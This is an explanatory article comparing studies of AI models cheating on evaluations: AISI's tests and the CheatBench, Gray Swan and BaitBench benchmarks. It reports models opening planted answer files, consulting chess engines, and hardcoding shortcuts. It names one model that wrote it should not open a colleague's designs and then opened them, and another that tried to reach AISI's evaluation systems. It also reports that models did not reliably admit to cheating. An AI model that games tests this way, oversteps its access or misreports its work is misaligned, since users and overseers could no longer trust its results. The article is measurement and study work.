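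The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating for the five models as 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI, the institute that ran the tests, found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training, including alignment training, substantially affects how often models cheat.

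Each model had 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). At that sample size, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. All five models were leading models from roughly the same period, so the test could have missed a trend that appears only over a wider range of capability.

The Center for AI Safety found much higher rates of cheating with a test designed to tempt models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in nine categories of task, including mathematical research, creative writing and board games. In one task, a manager asks the agent to design a protein as a test of its ability, and an old log file reveals where a colleague's designs are. Opening the designs counts as cheating, but finding the log doesn't. A tenth category measures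 how far a model's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinion, and the overall score is the average of all ten.

Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that, at the benchmark's launch in September 2026, scores ranged from 48.2 percent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4.6. The paper includes newer models, and its scores range much more widely, from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 47 percent.

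These averages combine tasks with very different cheating rates. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every episode of the menial computation tasks but never in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in all of its knowledge-work episodes and in only 2 percent of its board games. Many category scores come from about 20 episodes each, and at that sample size an observed rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate from 27 to 73 percent.

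The lowest rates come from the security startup Gray Swan, which measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent.

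### Why one model can have several rates

A fourth test shows how much the rate of cheating depends on the task. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build models that predict values in tables of synthetic data. In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as a single device, and share an offset that the other columns can't predict. An agent can look up a source's past values instead of learning the general pattern. This works on the public test data but fails on hidden data from new sources. Overall, 57.1 percent of verdicts classed a run as reward hacking.

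The next table gives the results for models that appear in more than one of these tests, along with the two versions of Astra.

| Model | AISI | BaitBench | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 50.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 75% | 62.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 47% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | 0.8% |

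GPT-5.4's cheating rate is more than three times as high in BaitBench as in AISI's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the Grok and Gemini models in both CheatBench's and Gray Swan's results, but the two sets of results differ on whether Grok or Gemini cheats more.

The two Astra figures are for different versions, so the fall from 47 to 0.8 percent could be due to the update, the change of test or both. The three models tested on both scored 1.2 to 2.7 times as high on CheatBench as on the other test, while the Astra figures differ by a factor of nearly 60. This suggests that the update reduced cheating, but there is another possible explanation.

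GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate depended heavily on whether the prompt stated a rule. In most of their tasks, Phan and colleagues leave it to common sense that the work should be honest. When they told the model to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, its cheating rate fell from 47.4 to 4.2 percent, and "Don't cheat!" lowered it to 2.8 percent. If Gray Swan's scenarios state their rules clearly, even the older version might have scored well on them.

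The own-work instruction had much less effect on other models. It lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score from 46.0 to 16.3 percent but raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 74.9 to 79.6 percent. In BaitBench, a warning against invalid methods cut the average rate by only 6.2 points. Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes manage a model's tendency to cheat, but imprecise wording can have unintended consequences.

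The definition of cheating also varies. In AISI's tests, it means leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules. In CheatBench, reading the first few lines of a planted answer file counts as cheating, even if the agent then discards them. In one puzzle, the agent has to count jigsaw pieces by eye and cheats if it enlarges the picture with code. BaitBench's central shortcut is closer to ordinary practice, since using the source of a measurement to predict its value is sensible if future data will come from the same sources.

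Some tests also make honest success impossible. The jigsaw checker in CheatBench rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts only a number planted in a file. In the writing task, the grader accepts only a near copy of another candidate's text. Phan and colleagues hide this from the agents so that the tasks look achievable. Scores on these tests therefore partly measure what a model does after repeated failure. This is also when an exploit has the largest advantage in training.

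Changing even one sentence of a prompt can change how often a model cheats. In a chess test, an earlier prompt challenged the model to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues replaced this challenge with a request to show its ability against other players. GPT-6 Astra's rate of consulting a chess engine fell from 90 to 15 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 percent to zero, in 20 games each. The cheating rate also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with Meta's own software and in 96.6 percent with a general-purpose alternative.

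### Finding a flaw and using it

To compare models, it helps to split the cheating rate into three parts:

cheating rate = P(flaw present) × P(noticed, if present) × P(used, if noticed).

Suppose one task in ten has a flaw that a model could exploit.

| Model | Flaw present | Noticed | Used | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Strong, uses flaws as readily | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% |
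| Strong, trained not to cheat | 10% | 80% | 2% | 0.16% |

Here greater capability makes the model cheat eight times as often, but training more than reverses the increase. The last model cheats least often of the three, even though it detects eight times as many flaws as the first.

CheatBench provides some evidence that newer models notice more opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of the planted clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also used a larger share of the clues they found, so in this comparison newer training had not generally made models less likely to take an opportunity they noticed.

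GPT-6 Astra's response to a stated rule shows that the third part can fall without any loss of capability, although the rule may also have stopped the model from looking for clues. Developers can reduce the first part too. When Thaman protected the grader's files, checked each step more strictly and varied intermediate outputs, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

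A low cheating rate may also mean that a model did very little. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in BaitBench, 20.8 percent, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the remaining runs, its rate was 46.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1 percent.

The three parts are not independent, because a model that is willing to cheat may also search harder for a way to do it, and can create an opportunity that nobody planted. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then searched the file system for the colleague's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them, then opened them with its next command. During one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems.

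The formula also leaves out accidents, in which a model exploits a flaw without noticing it. Most of the early exploits that EleutherAI examined seemed unplanned. Greater capability might make accidents rarer, since a better solution is less likely to pass a faulty test for the wrong reason.

### Trends within one developer's models

Comparing successive models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training, but cheating still rises in some comparisons and falls in others. In CheatBench's photo-location task, Gemini 2.5 Pro never cheated and Gemini 3.8 Flash always did. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the cheating rate rose from 5 to 70 percent in protein design but fell from 95 to 35 percent in creative writing. The average rate over the nine categories that use agents fell from 48.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 to about 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

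In these results, cheating doesn't consistently rise or fall as models become more capable. CheatBench and Gray Swan each found large differences between developers within a single set of tasks. A highly capable model can also have a low cheating rate. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate in CheatBench, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did best in Gray Swan's test.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. It avoids comparing numbers across papers whose methods differ enough to change what the numbers measure, and it treats reported cases of exploitation as examples rather than estimates of how common it is. By the same reasoning, a list of commercial models can't reveal a scale effect, because size, training and agent software all change together. A better test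 would be to train models of several sizes with the same data and rewards, then give them the same tasks with and without further training against cheating.

### From a test rate to a million tasks

Even the lowest cheating rate in these surveys would produce many cases at the scale of public use. If agents attempt a million tasks that each offer an opportunity to cheat, they would cheat 8,000 times at a rate of 0.8 percent and 628,000 times at a rate of 62.8 percent. If only one task in a hundred offers an opportunity, those counts fall to 80 and 6,280. Gray Swan argues that agents get such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work and that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero. If a user's agent gets 50 opportunities a day, a rate of 0.8 percent means a 33 percent chance that it cheats at least once each day.

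These calculations assume that the test rate carries over to ordinary work, which it may not. Most real tasks contain no planted answer file, and an honest attempt usually has some chance of success, so actual rates could be much lower. They could also be higher, because users often give vague instructions and the result may go unchecked. Real prompts can also differ from test prompts, as with forecasts of rare harmful responses.

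The figures also depend on how well evaluators detect cheating. The US standards agency NIST, which searched old test transcripts for cheating, says its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. Evaluators can't rely on asking the model instead, because models in AISI's experiments did not consistently admit to cheating. Those models described cheating as wrong less than half the time.

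CheatBench shows no sign that models cheat less in tests when they suspect that someone is watching. Agents that said they suspected the test was about honesty cheated in 74.6 percent of episodes, compared with 62.3 percent for the rest. This doesn't mean that suspicion encourages cheating, since an agent that finds the bait has both a reason to be suspicious and a chance to cheat.

An average can also hide which scenarios the cheating happens in. A rate of 0.8 percent over 25 equally weighted scenarios could mean 0.8 percent in each, or 20 percent in one and zero in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see cheating at 25 times the published rate, and most other companies might never see it.
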